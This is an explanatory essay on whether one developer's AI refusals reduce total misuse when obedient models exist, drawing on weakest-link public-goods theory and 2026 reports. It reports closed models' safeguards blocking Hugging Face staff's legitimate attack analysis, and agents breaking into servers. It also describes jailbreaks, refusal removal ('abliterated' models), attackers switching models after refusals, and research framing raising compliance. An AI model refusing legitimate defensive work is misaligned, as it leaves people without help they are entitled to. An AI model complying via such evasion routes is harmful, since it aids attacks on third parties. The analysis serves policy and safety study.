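# Refusing AI models and obedient alternatives: when one developer's choice reduces misuse

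## What a refusing model is, and how models reach their users

A company that trains an AI model also decides how the model responds to requests for help with serious harm, such as a bombing, a computer intrusion or a fraud. It can train the model to do whatever its user asks, or to refuse some requests no matter who makes them. How well a refusal protects other people depends partly on what else the refused person can use, and by 2026 that person had many models to choose from.

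OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to plan a covert influence operation against the prime minister of Japan. The model refused. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit internal status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the police had launched the operation anyway, without its model. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. OpenAI's summary does not identify which tool, if any, the police used for the planning instead. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a clearer case of switching, in which an attacker dropped a model that refused and moved to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

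The official and the attacker were both misusers, people who seek a model's help to deliberately cause harm. Cases like theirs motivate the weakest-link argument, the claim that one developer's refusals hardly change total misuse.

### What the model follows

In AI safety, alignment means getting a model to use its abilities in line with someone's intentions or values. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that this someone may be the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call the group whose goals the AI's goals should match the alignment target. The term can also cover a set of values, and in this wider sense a developer's alignment target is whatever the developer trains its model to follow.

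Much alignment research asks how to make a model follow its intended target at all. Suppose any developer could do this easily and reliably, for any target. The choice of target would then determine what help a misuser gets. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from an argument by Friederich, who reasons that a completely aligned AI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Any operator can turn the AI to private ends, and because the AI's goals give no weight to people other than the operators, those goals don't limit how badly outsiders may fare. A model trained purely to follow its user will help a fraudster as faithfully as it helps an accountant. Better alignment makes the fraudster's help more dependable, while poor alignment would get in the fraudster's way, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that keeps drifting from the plan's purpose.

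Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the argument depends on who belongs to A. If A includes every being whose interests count morally, the AI has no one outside A to disregard, and misuse no longer follows from the definition of alignment. No developer can train a model directly on everyone's interests. The closest current practice is to try to make models "helpful, harmless and honest", where harmlessness means withholding dangerous output even when it is true and the user wants it.

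Their paper concerns hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive task, and they say only that the same tension might exist, in milder form, for present systems. A model that follows its user will also follow a malicious user, however capable the model is, though the size of the possible harm depends on its capability.

A refusing model is one whose alignment target includes declining requests for serious harm, whoever asks. An obedient model carries out harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, either because its developer designed it that way or because someone modified it later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to pass on hazardous information, and that training it to be harmless counteracts this. A developer who builds a refusing model has therefore already built most of what an obedient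 model needs.

Commercial chatbots fall between the two definitions. In a test described in Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and questioned ten chatbots. Eight assisted in more than half of their responses, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped. Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini.

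A chatbot with a relatively high refusal rate can still help someone plan an attack. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, posing as ordinary users, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. They needed less than twelve hours, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. The two results are compatible because the first test measured how often a chatbot helps, while the second tested whether persistent people can get help at all. A "refusing model" is therefore one that has been trained to tend to refuse, and the strength of that tendency varies between models.

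Refusals also affect people who mean no harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, its staff tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards treated this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, so Hugging Face turned to models it could run itself. Other people object to refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, complains in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable. Demand for obedient models therefore comes from people defending against attacks and people who object to refusals, as well as from misusers, which helps explain why people make these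 models openly.

### Trained refusals and the protections around them

Developers teach models to refuse mainly through fine-tuning, which means training a model on additional data after its initial training to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training favours the kinds of answers they rated highly. If raters approve of refusals to dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse them. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model gives the ratings instead. Nearly all leading developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them.

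All of this ends up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Other protections sit outside the weights, in the service that runs the model:

- Input filters check a request before the model receives it, and output filters check the answer before the user does.
- Monitoring looks for signs of malicious use across a customer's activity.
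- Identity checks establish who the customer is, and account bans shut a customer out.

A service can also redirect a risky request to another model. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 send such requests to Claude Opus, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*.

A person can try again after a trained refusal, but the protections around the model let the company act against that person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other firms. OpenAI could reconstruct the operation against the Japanese prime minister because the status reports had passed through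 its own service.

A ban only removes access. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over usage linked to violent activity. Eight months later, the person linked to the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Malay Mail reported that the company had seen no sign of an imminent attack and so had not told the police.

Misusers can sometimes defeat these protections without changing the weights. Jailbreaking means writing prompts meant to get past a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. One crowdsourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Bengio and colleagues judge that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. When the developer of a closed service discovers a jailbreak, it can retrain the model, adjust the filters or close the user's account.

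Once someone downloads the weights, the trained refusals and the surrounding protections come apart.

| Protection | On the developer's own service | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous material left out of the training data | Limits what the model can do | Persists, though further training can put material back |
| Trained refusals | Operate, apart from jailbreaks | Persist until someone modifies the weights |
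| Input and output filters | Operate on every request | Absent unless the new operator installs them |
| Monitoring | Lets the developer see misuse | Absent on private machines |
| Identity checks and account bans | Control who may use the model | Absent |
| Later corrections | Reach all users | Reach only those who choose to install them |

Most of the dispute about downloadable models concerns the second row. Anthropic tested one such model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, both as released and after removing its refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the released version refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. The modified version refused 6% of the time, and a modified copy of the lighter variant, GLM-5.3-Flash, refused 14% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial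 interest in this comparison. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the wider research that Bengio and colleagues review, which finds that safeguards on downloadable models are much easier to remove. GLM-5.3 is thus a refusing model as released, but it can be modified into an obedient one.

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge to help even if someone removes its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities, and developers struggle to filter very large datasets accurately.

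### Forms of release

A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner, which can monitor use and ban accounts. Users type into an app or connect other software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. This lets customers change how the model behaves without having its weights.

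Developers offer some closed models only to users they select. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April 2026 and made it available to certain technology companies. Its Project Glasswing gave software developers access to a model of that class so that they could fix flaws in their software before such models were released more widely. How readily a restricted model refuses makes no difference to a misuser who has no access to it. These restrictions can be temporary, since an AI developer may release a model to progressively larger groups and look for problems at each stage.

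An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, although many come without the training code or data, and some, such as Meta's Llama models, carry restrictive licences. Open weights let researchers with little money study and adapt a model that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. After release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

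Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. A thief could remove the model's refusals, and none of the developer's filters or bans would apply. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

Companies that distribute an open-weight model also have some control over how it reaches users. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub store the files that people download. They can remove models modified for harmful purposes, which significantly hinders casual misusers, though motivated ones can look for copies elsewhere. Hugging Face still lists thousands of models with their refusals removed.

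Companies, possibly including the developer, run open-weight models on their own hardware and sell access. They matter more for larger models. A modified GLM-5.3, for instance, needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable level, as Tom's Hardware points out, and few individuals own that much. Like the developer of a closed model, a company that runs the model for them can choose to filter requests, monitor use and ban customers.

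A hacking campaign shows how an attacker can use an AI service that has few safety restrictions. Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, traced the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* recounts that the attacker's AI agent accidentally exposed its own files, which let the researchers read the instructions the attacker had sent to the models. The attacker chose DeepSeek, whose developer publishes open-weight models, to find targets and launch attacks, although the confirmed damage came from manual work. Forkast, a trade outlet, attributes the choice to safety controls at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had blocked the attacker's requests. It reports that the attacker used DeepSeek through its API, which lacked comparable restrictions, and so didn't need to download the weights or remove any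 refusals.

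## The weakest-link argument and its four premises

If most misusers can switch models as easily as the attacker who turned to DeepSeek, a developer that trains its model to refuse changes who supplies the help but hardly changes aggregate misuse. Aggregate misuse is the total expected harm from deliberate misuse across all available models. This weakest-link argument takes its name from economics, where a similar question arose about flood defences and other goods that people pay for separately and enjoy together.

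### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists call something a public good if everyone in a group benefits from it, including those who paid nothing towards it. They traditionally assumed that the amount available to the group is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If x1, x2, …, xn are the members' contributions and X is the amount everyone gets, the three rules are:

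- Summation: X = x1 + x2 + … + xn
- Weakest link: X = min(x1, x2, …, xn)
- Best shot: X = max(x1, x2, …, xn)

His example of the weakest-link rule was a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dike on their own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island once it rises over the lowest dike, so a landowner who builds higher than that gains nothing. The best-shot rule applies when a group needs only one success, as when several laboratories look for the same cure.

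Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's work. Person i puts in effort xi at a cost of ci per unit and receives value vi if the system works. The probability that it works, P, rises with F, where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's effort. Person i's expected payoff is therefore

P(F) × vi − ci × xi

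Under the summation rule, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the reliability of the whole system, because nobody gains by working harder than that person. Varian also shows that adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable when their costs differ, since each newcomer may have a higher cost than everyone before, but makes no difference when they are all identical. AI developers differ widely in how much they care about misuse and in what refusals cost them, so on this model each additional developer tends to lower the minimum level of effort to prevent misuse.

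Varian illustrates the rules with city walls. A single wall of uneven height makes a city only as safe as its lowest point, while several complete walls make it as safe as the highest one. AI models are like stretches of a single wall, because a misuser needs help from only one of them. The filters, monitoring and account bans around one model are more like successive walls, because a misuser has to get past them all. A developer can therefore make its own service much safer by adding layers without making other developers' models any harder to misuse.

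### The misuser's best option

The AI version of the argument often appears as a slogan, such as "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", the subtitle of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the same attacks against four leading models and found that the estimated cost of reliably defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. It argues that a refused attacker will probably try several models until they find a weak one, settle for something less severe or attract the attention of security staff. The tests measured the safeguards but not what refused attackers do next, so that part of the case is an informed guess.

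The slogan is false if taken literally. A tiny model that obeys every request but can't write a working program has the weakest possible protection, yet it doesn't determine the risk of misuse, because a misuser gets nothing useful from it. FAR.AI avoids this problem by limiting its claim to "reachable, frontier models". That limit is too strict for some harms, since a model well behind the frontier may still write fraudulent emails well.

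A more exact version starts from one misuser. Let h(m) be the harm this person can be expected to cause with model m, after allowing for the model's capability, its refusals, its cost and the risk of detection. Let h0 be the expected harm with no model at all. A misuser who is free to choose, and chooses well, causes

max(h0, h(1), h(2), …, h(n))

The model that gives the largest value is the misuser's best option. Hirshleifer's minimum rule still applies, because the largest expected harm corresponds to the lowest protection once protection is adjusted for what each model can do. But the weakest link may now be a very capable model with moderate safeguards. Given FAR.AI's hundredfold spread, a refusing model that people can defeat with little effort may also be a better option for a misuser than a mediocre model that obeys every request.

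A refusal therefore hinders only those misusers for whom the model would have been the best option, and each of them can still use their next-best option. If that option is nearly as good, the developer has achieved little.

Google DeepMind takes a similar view of its own policies. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the safety and security of frontier models a global public good, and states that its adoption of certain mitigations would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". An organisation whose model is nobody's best option is presumably not relevant in this sense. Even so, "only if all" assumes the pure minimum rule, and there are softer ones. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

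X = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

Summation gives every contribution a weight of 1, whereas the weakest-link rule gives the smallest contribution a weight of 1 and all others 0. Other rules fall between these two, giving the smallest contribution the most weight and the others some. Misuse probably belongs in this middle range if some people give up after a refusal instead of looking for another model, because each refusing model then stops a few of them.

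The island example also leaves out private protection. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a worried landowner can build a dike around their whole property, at greater expense, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. Potential victims of misuse can protect themselves too. For example, a hospital can secure its own network without the developers' cooperation, which reduces the harm an attacker can do with any model, obedient or refusing.

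### The four premises

The weakest-link argument needs four premises:

1. Availability: an obedient model is available to the people who would misuse the refusing one.
2. Adequacy: the obedient model is capable enough for the harm they intend.
3. Substitution: refused misusers switch to it.
4. Independence: the refusing model does not itself change the obedient ones.

Obedient models can be available even if no company sells them, because people can modify open-weight models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a single such modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards.

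Whether an obedient model is good enough depends on the harm. The same model may serve a fraudster as well as the best model would but be of little use to someone planning a sophisticated intrusion, so the argument can hold for fraud but not for intrusions.

Substitution is a claim about how people behave after a refusal. A refused misuser may move to another AI model (displacement), give up, or carry on without one. A small mathematical model of an attacker and a defender in Varian's paper gives some idea of who persists. The chance that the system fails depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. When effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to what they have at stake, than it is for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep things that way. In the opposite case, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps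 trying. The model has only one target, so it leaves out the option of going elsewhere, but it suggests that the same refusal could end an idle attempt and barely delay someone with a lot to gain.

Independence is easy to overlook because people rarely state it. The weakest-link argument depends on the obedient models staying the same whatever the refusing developer does, but they might not. Refusals might annoy enough legitimate users that some of them build better obedient models. Other developers might follow the example of refusing. Other companies might train obedient models on a refusing model's answers.

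The argument is stronger if alignment is easy. If developers could reliably train a model to follow any target, they could train it to obey as easily as to refuse, and anyone with access to the weights could choose between the two. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the inventors of constitutional AI conceded in 2022 that their method makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including "pernicious systems".

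Better alignment techniques would also make refusals more reliable, so fewer misusers would persuade a refusing model to help. This would reduce misuse of the developer's own service, but it would do little to stop a misuser who can use an equally capable obedient model instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the effect of alignment techniques on misuse depends mainly on who has access to the models, and that open weights leave the most room for catastrophic misuse.

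### The harm one refusal removes

The premises are matters of degree, and a short calculation shows how they combine. Suppose the developer of model A is deciding whether to make it obedient or refusing. Define:

- N, the number of misusers who would use A if it obeyed
- j, the share of them who would get past its refusal, for instance by jailbreaking it
- d, the share of the remaining misusers who would switch to their next option, model B
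- hA, hB and h0, the expected harm per misuser with A, with B and with no model

If A obeys, the expected harm from these people is N × hA. If A refuses, a share j still get its help and cause hA each. Of the other 1 − j, a share d use B and cause hB each, while the rest have no model and cause h0 each. The total is then

N × [j × hA + (1 − j) × (d × hB + (1 − d) × h0)]

Subtracting this from N × hA gives the harm that the refusal removes:

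N(1 − j)[hA − d hB − (1 − d)h0]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that N = 1,000, j = 0.2, d = 0.6, hA = 0.010, hB = 0.006 and h0 = 0.002. If one unit of harm is one serious attack, a misuser with model A has a 1% chance of carrying one out. If A obeys, the expected number of attacks is 10. If A refuses, 200 people get past the refusal and carry out an expected 2 attacks, 480 switch to B and carry out 2.88, and the remaining 320 go without a model and carry out 0.64. The total is 5.52, so the refusal prevents 4.48 expected attacks, or about 45% of the original harm.

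An estimate that covered only model A would show attacks made with A's help falling from 10 to 2. That figure is appropriate for some purposes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), for example, describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a specified level, and focuses on protections for AI assistants offered through an API. But of the 8 attacks no longer made with A's help, 3.52 still happen, either with B's help or with none.

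The formula can also take this form:

N(1 − j)[(hA − hB) + (1 − d)(hB − h0)]

Everyone who fails to get past the refusal loses the difference between A and B. Those who don't switch also lose the difference between B and no model. In the example these two parts come to 3.2 and 1.28 attacks. Changing the inputs shows how much of the weakest-link argument rests on each premise:

| Change to the example | Expected attacks after A refuses |
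|---|---|
| None | 5.52 |
| Every refused misuser switches (d = 1) | 6.80 |
| B is as useful as A (hB = 0.010) | 7.44 |
| Every refused misuser switches and B is as useful as A | 10.00 |
| No obedient model is available (d = 0) | 3.60 |
| Most misusers get past the refusal (j = 0.9) | 9.44 |

Adequacy and substitution must both hold almost completely before the refusal becomes worthless. If B matches A exactly but four in ten refused people don't look for it, the refusal still removes about a quarter of the harm. In the last row, the refusal fails because the misusers never had to leave A. That is a failure of A's safeguards and doesn't support the weakest-link argument.

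The formula's averages can make refusals look more effective than they are, because misusers who can get past a refusal are probably more skilled than the rest and would cause more harm apiece. Suppose the 200 who get past it account for half of the original 10 attacks. The refused 800 then account for 5 attacks instead of 8, and if the attacks they would still carry out by other means fall in proportion, the refusal removes 2.8 attacks instead of 4.48. Those who switch may also cause more harm than average, since the most determined people are likely to search hardest for a replacement.

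The formula also assumes that A's refusal doesn't change hB, which is the independence premise. If the refusal led someone to improve B until hB rose from 0.006 to 0.008, it would prevent 3.52 attacks by this group. But the improvement would also help misusers who were already using B and aren't counted in N. If there were 500 of them, they would carry out one more attack, and the net reduction would be 2.52. A refusal that encouraged other developers to refuse would prevent more attacks than the formula implies.

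### When two developers face the same choice

So far B has been obedient whatever A's developer does. Now suppose A and B are equally capable, each would serve 500 of the 1,000 misusers, and no other useful model exists. The values hA = hB = 0.010, h0 = 0.002 and j = 0.2 stay the same, and 95% of the people one model turns away try the other.

If only A refuses, it turns away 400 people. Of these, 380 move to B and cause as much harm as before, and the other 20 use no model. Expected attacks fall from 10 to 9.84. They would fall by the same amount if only B refused.

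If both models refuse, a misuser whom one turns away has no obedient model to move to. Expected attacks fall to 3.6 if the same fifth of misusers can get past either model. If everyone tries both models and has a fresh one-in-five chance at the second, 36% get through and expected attacks fall to 4.88. Either model refusing alone would remove 0.16 attacks, while both refusing together removes more than 5. The value of A's refusal therefore depends almost entirely on what B's developer does.

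Brooks reproduces a textbook game with the same structure. Each of two players can pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both contribute.

| One player's payoff | Other player contributes | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1 | −1 |
| Do not contribute | 0 | 0 |

If both contribute, neither gains by stopping. If neither contributes, neither gains by starting alone. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing their own choice while the other's stays the same. (There is also a third, in which each player contributes half the time at random.)

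If "contribute" means "train the model to refuse", the weakest-link argument becomes partly self-fulfilling. A developer who expects the other to train an obedient model is right that training its own to refuse would be a waste. If both developers reason this way, both will train obedient models and confirm each other's expectations. They could instead have settled on training both models to refuse, and each would have been better off.

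Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good much less severely under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more severely under the best-shot rule than under either. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can leave the work to others, because anyone who contributes less than the rest lowers the protection for everyone, themselves included. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). The results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules when subjects moved one after another, but subjects who moved simultaneously made only partial progress towards the ideal. Varian's analysis explains why moving in sequence helps. The first player knows that the second will match any effort up to a point, so the first has no reason to settle for a worse equilibrium. Developers who publish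 their policies before their competitors decide are arguably closer to the sequential case.

Larger groups do worse. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, review experiments in which cooperation held up with two players and fairly well with three, but contributions in bigger groups typically fell quickly towards the minimum. In the standard version each player picks a whole number k from 1 to 7 and earns

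0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k

where m is the lowest number anyone picks. If everyone picks 7, everyone earns 1.3. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns 0.1, and a player who picks 1 earns 0.7 no matter what. One unreliable member is enough to make 7 a bad choice, and the more members there are, the more likely it is that one of them is unreliable.

Cartwright and colleagues then ran the game with four players and let one choose publicly before the others. This raised contributions in a significant number of groups, but in most groups they stayed low despite the leader's efforts. Whether the leader had volunteered or been picked at random made no difference. A developer that refuses publicly and hopes others will follow is leading by example in roughly this sense, although companies, unlike these players, can also negotiate and sign agreements.

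Theory does not guarantee the good outcome either. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that the minimum rule allows a continuous range of equilibria, from zero up to the lowest level that any player would choose for themselves. They say that experiments have not supported Hirshleifer's expectation that players would reach the best of these. They also studied rules slightly softer than the minimum, each with a single equilibrium. As those rules approach the minimum, their equilibrium usually approaches one other than the best.

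AI developers also face two difficulties that players in these games don't. First, an obedient developer may win the customers that a refusing competitor turns away. If that business were worth more than 1 in the two-player game above, obeying would be the better choice whatever the other developer did. The game would then become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than joint refusal. Second, some suppliers of obedient models object to refusals on principle, as Weidmann does. In Varian's terms, their benefit from joint refusal is zero or negative, so reassurance that others will contribute would not persuade them to do the same. Whether they undo the benefit of other developers' refusals depends on how capable their models are.

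Varian's remedy for weakest-link systems is a negligence rule. A court sets a level of due care, and anyone who falls below it pays for the failure, which gives each party a reason to meet the level if the others do. Making the parties pay for any failure, however careful they had been, would not generally produce the right level of effort. FAR.AI has published a minimal standard for safeguards that could serve as the level of due care. It consists of defences that developers already use, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. A negligence rule could move two companies from both offering obedient models to both offering models that refuse. It would have much less effect on an anonymous person who modifies an open-weight model.

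### Total harm and the chance of one catastrophe

A cut from 10 expected attacks to 5.52 is large if every attack counts. It looks very different to someone whose concern is whether a catastrophe happens at all. Let L be the expected number of catastrophes over some period. If many people each have a small chance of causing one, and the events are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − exp(−L)

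where exp(−L) is the probability that none occurs. With L = 10 the probability of at least one catastrophe is 99.995%, and with L = 5.52 it is 99.6%. The refusal has prevented nearly half of the catastrophes and made almost no difference to whether there is one.

If there are 10 misusers instead of 1,000 and everything else in the first example stays the same, refusing lowers L from 0.1 to 0.0552 and the probability of at least one catastrophe from 9.5% to 5.4%. The refusal now removes over two fifths of the risk.

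Which of the two measures to use depends on the harm. Frauds and computer intrusions add up, so preventing half of them is about half as good as preventing them all. For an event from which a society could not recover, only the first occurrence matters. In that case, the common objection that "someone will do it anyway" is strong if L would stay well above 1 despite the refusal, and weak if L is small. People who think very few misusers could cause such an event, even with the best model's help, therefore have more reason to value a single developer's refusal than people who think many could.

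Treating the events as independent is a simplification, because one attack may inspire imitators. Catastrophes would then come in clusters, and the chance of having any would be lower for the same L. Reducing L also delays the first catastrophe. If L is the expected number per year and the rate is steady, a cut from 10 to 5.52 lengthens the average wait from about 37 days to about 66. The extra month helps if defenders can use it, for example to fix the software flaw that the attack would have exploited.

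## Availability: where obedient models come from

The first premise of the weakest-link argument is that people refused by one model can get an obedient one. This requires that an obedient model exists, and that they can find it and either run it or reach someone who does. In 2026 they could look for one in four places.

| Source | What a misuser needs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose developer trained few refusals | An account, or a computer that can run the weights | The developer, but only on its own service |
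| Closed model whose refusals fail | An account and some persistence | The developer |
| Open-weight model that someone modified to comply | The file and a computer that can run it | Hosting sites, but only for the copies they store |
| Service or unsecured server running an obedient model | An internet connection, and sometimes payment | Whoever operates the server |

### Developers that train few refusals

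Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.3, goes by Z.ai outside China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the version before GLM-5.3 and compares refusals across developers.

CAISI gave the models 30 plainly malicious requests for help with computer attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI also set ten longer tasks in which the model had to work step by step towards an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). These tasks had no openly malicious framing, and GLM-5.2 never refused. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

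GLM-5.2 therefore refuses some requests and obeys others. It will probably refuse someone who openly asks for help with sabotage, but it will probably help someone who asks for an exploit without giving a reason. So the availability premise can be true for one harm and false for another, and it is true more often for misusers who know how to hide their purpose.

CAISI tested the US models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters. The comparison realistically reflects the choice facing a misuser who can run a model privately, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. CAISI also warns that models may behave differently on Z.ai's own service.

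Tests of newer Chinese models gave similar results for computer attacks. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it tested (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Z.ai had delayed that model's release by two weeks for extra safety testing, so a developer can evidently do some safety work and still release a model that complies with such requests.

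Anthropic's researchers give a harsher assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They were assessing a competitor's product, but Irregular's result points the same way. GLM-5.3 can refuse undisguised requests about as often as Claude and still be much easier to persuade to comply.

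Chinese developers also differ from one another. In 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. The most secure responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. For GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. Reporting this strength makes CAISI's criticisms somewhat more credible, because one might expect an agency with a mandate to compare American models with those of "adversary" countries to play down such strengths.

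### A comparison of 27 models on terrorism

A model's country of origin and form of release are both poor predictors of whether it will refuse. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026) describes a benchmark on which Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest. MiniMax, from China, came close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with two open-weight models modified to remove their refusals.

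Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit, put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist activities to 27 models, each as a single question with no follow-up. Graders judged that about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily turn up. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway, so a crude count could wrongly include these answers as refusals.

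The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which probably raised the group's average only slightly. If every model received the same number of prompts, these two account for about 7% of the answers, and without them the share of helpful answers would still be at least 28%. Most of the helpful answers therefore came from models as their developers had released them.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. When the testers presented an otherwise identical request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This resembles CAISI's finding about exploits, in that many refusals depend on what users say they intend, which a misuser can leave out or lie about.

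The benchmark is better at showing that refusals are inconsistent than at ranking developers. If the prompts were split evenly, each model would get about 92, or three or four for each of the 26 kinds of misuse covered. With so few answers, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between two models with mid-range scores could be due to chance. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the results show little about closed models as a group. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor because the prompts were all in English and covered 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse, and the testers had no second attempt.

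The average also understates what a misuser could get, because a person can put the same question to several models and keep the best answer. If each model refused 80% of the time, independently of the others, someone who tried five would have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer. Real models tend to refuse the same requests, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, when several other developers are permissive, one developer's refusals restrict availability much less than its refusal rate suggests.

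### Closed chatbots whose refusals fail

For some harms, a misuser can use a publicly available chatbot instead of an open-weight model. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN questioned ten chatbots about planning violence, Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Someone Claude refused could have opened Perplexity or Meta AI in a browser, without special hardware or technical skill.

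Such help is convenient for a misuser but unreliable, because either company can correct its model or ban the account.

Jailbreaks work on open-weight models too. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, spent a week trying to jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. By the end, the model was producing instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, CBS News reports. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem and received no reply. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model quickly, the fix would not have changed copies that people had already downloaded.

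### Counting modified models

People who remove an open-weight model's refusals often publish the result under the label "abliterated", and journalists have counted the models on Hugging Face that carry this label. An NPR report carried by WXXI News gives counts for 2024 and May 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) gives one for July 2026 in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, and CBS News gives one for October.

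| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | "Abliterated" models | About 600 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | "Abliterated" models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags, including "abliterated" | Over 6,500 |
| CBS News | October 2026 | Results for the search phrase "abliterated" | Over 8,000 |

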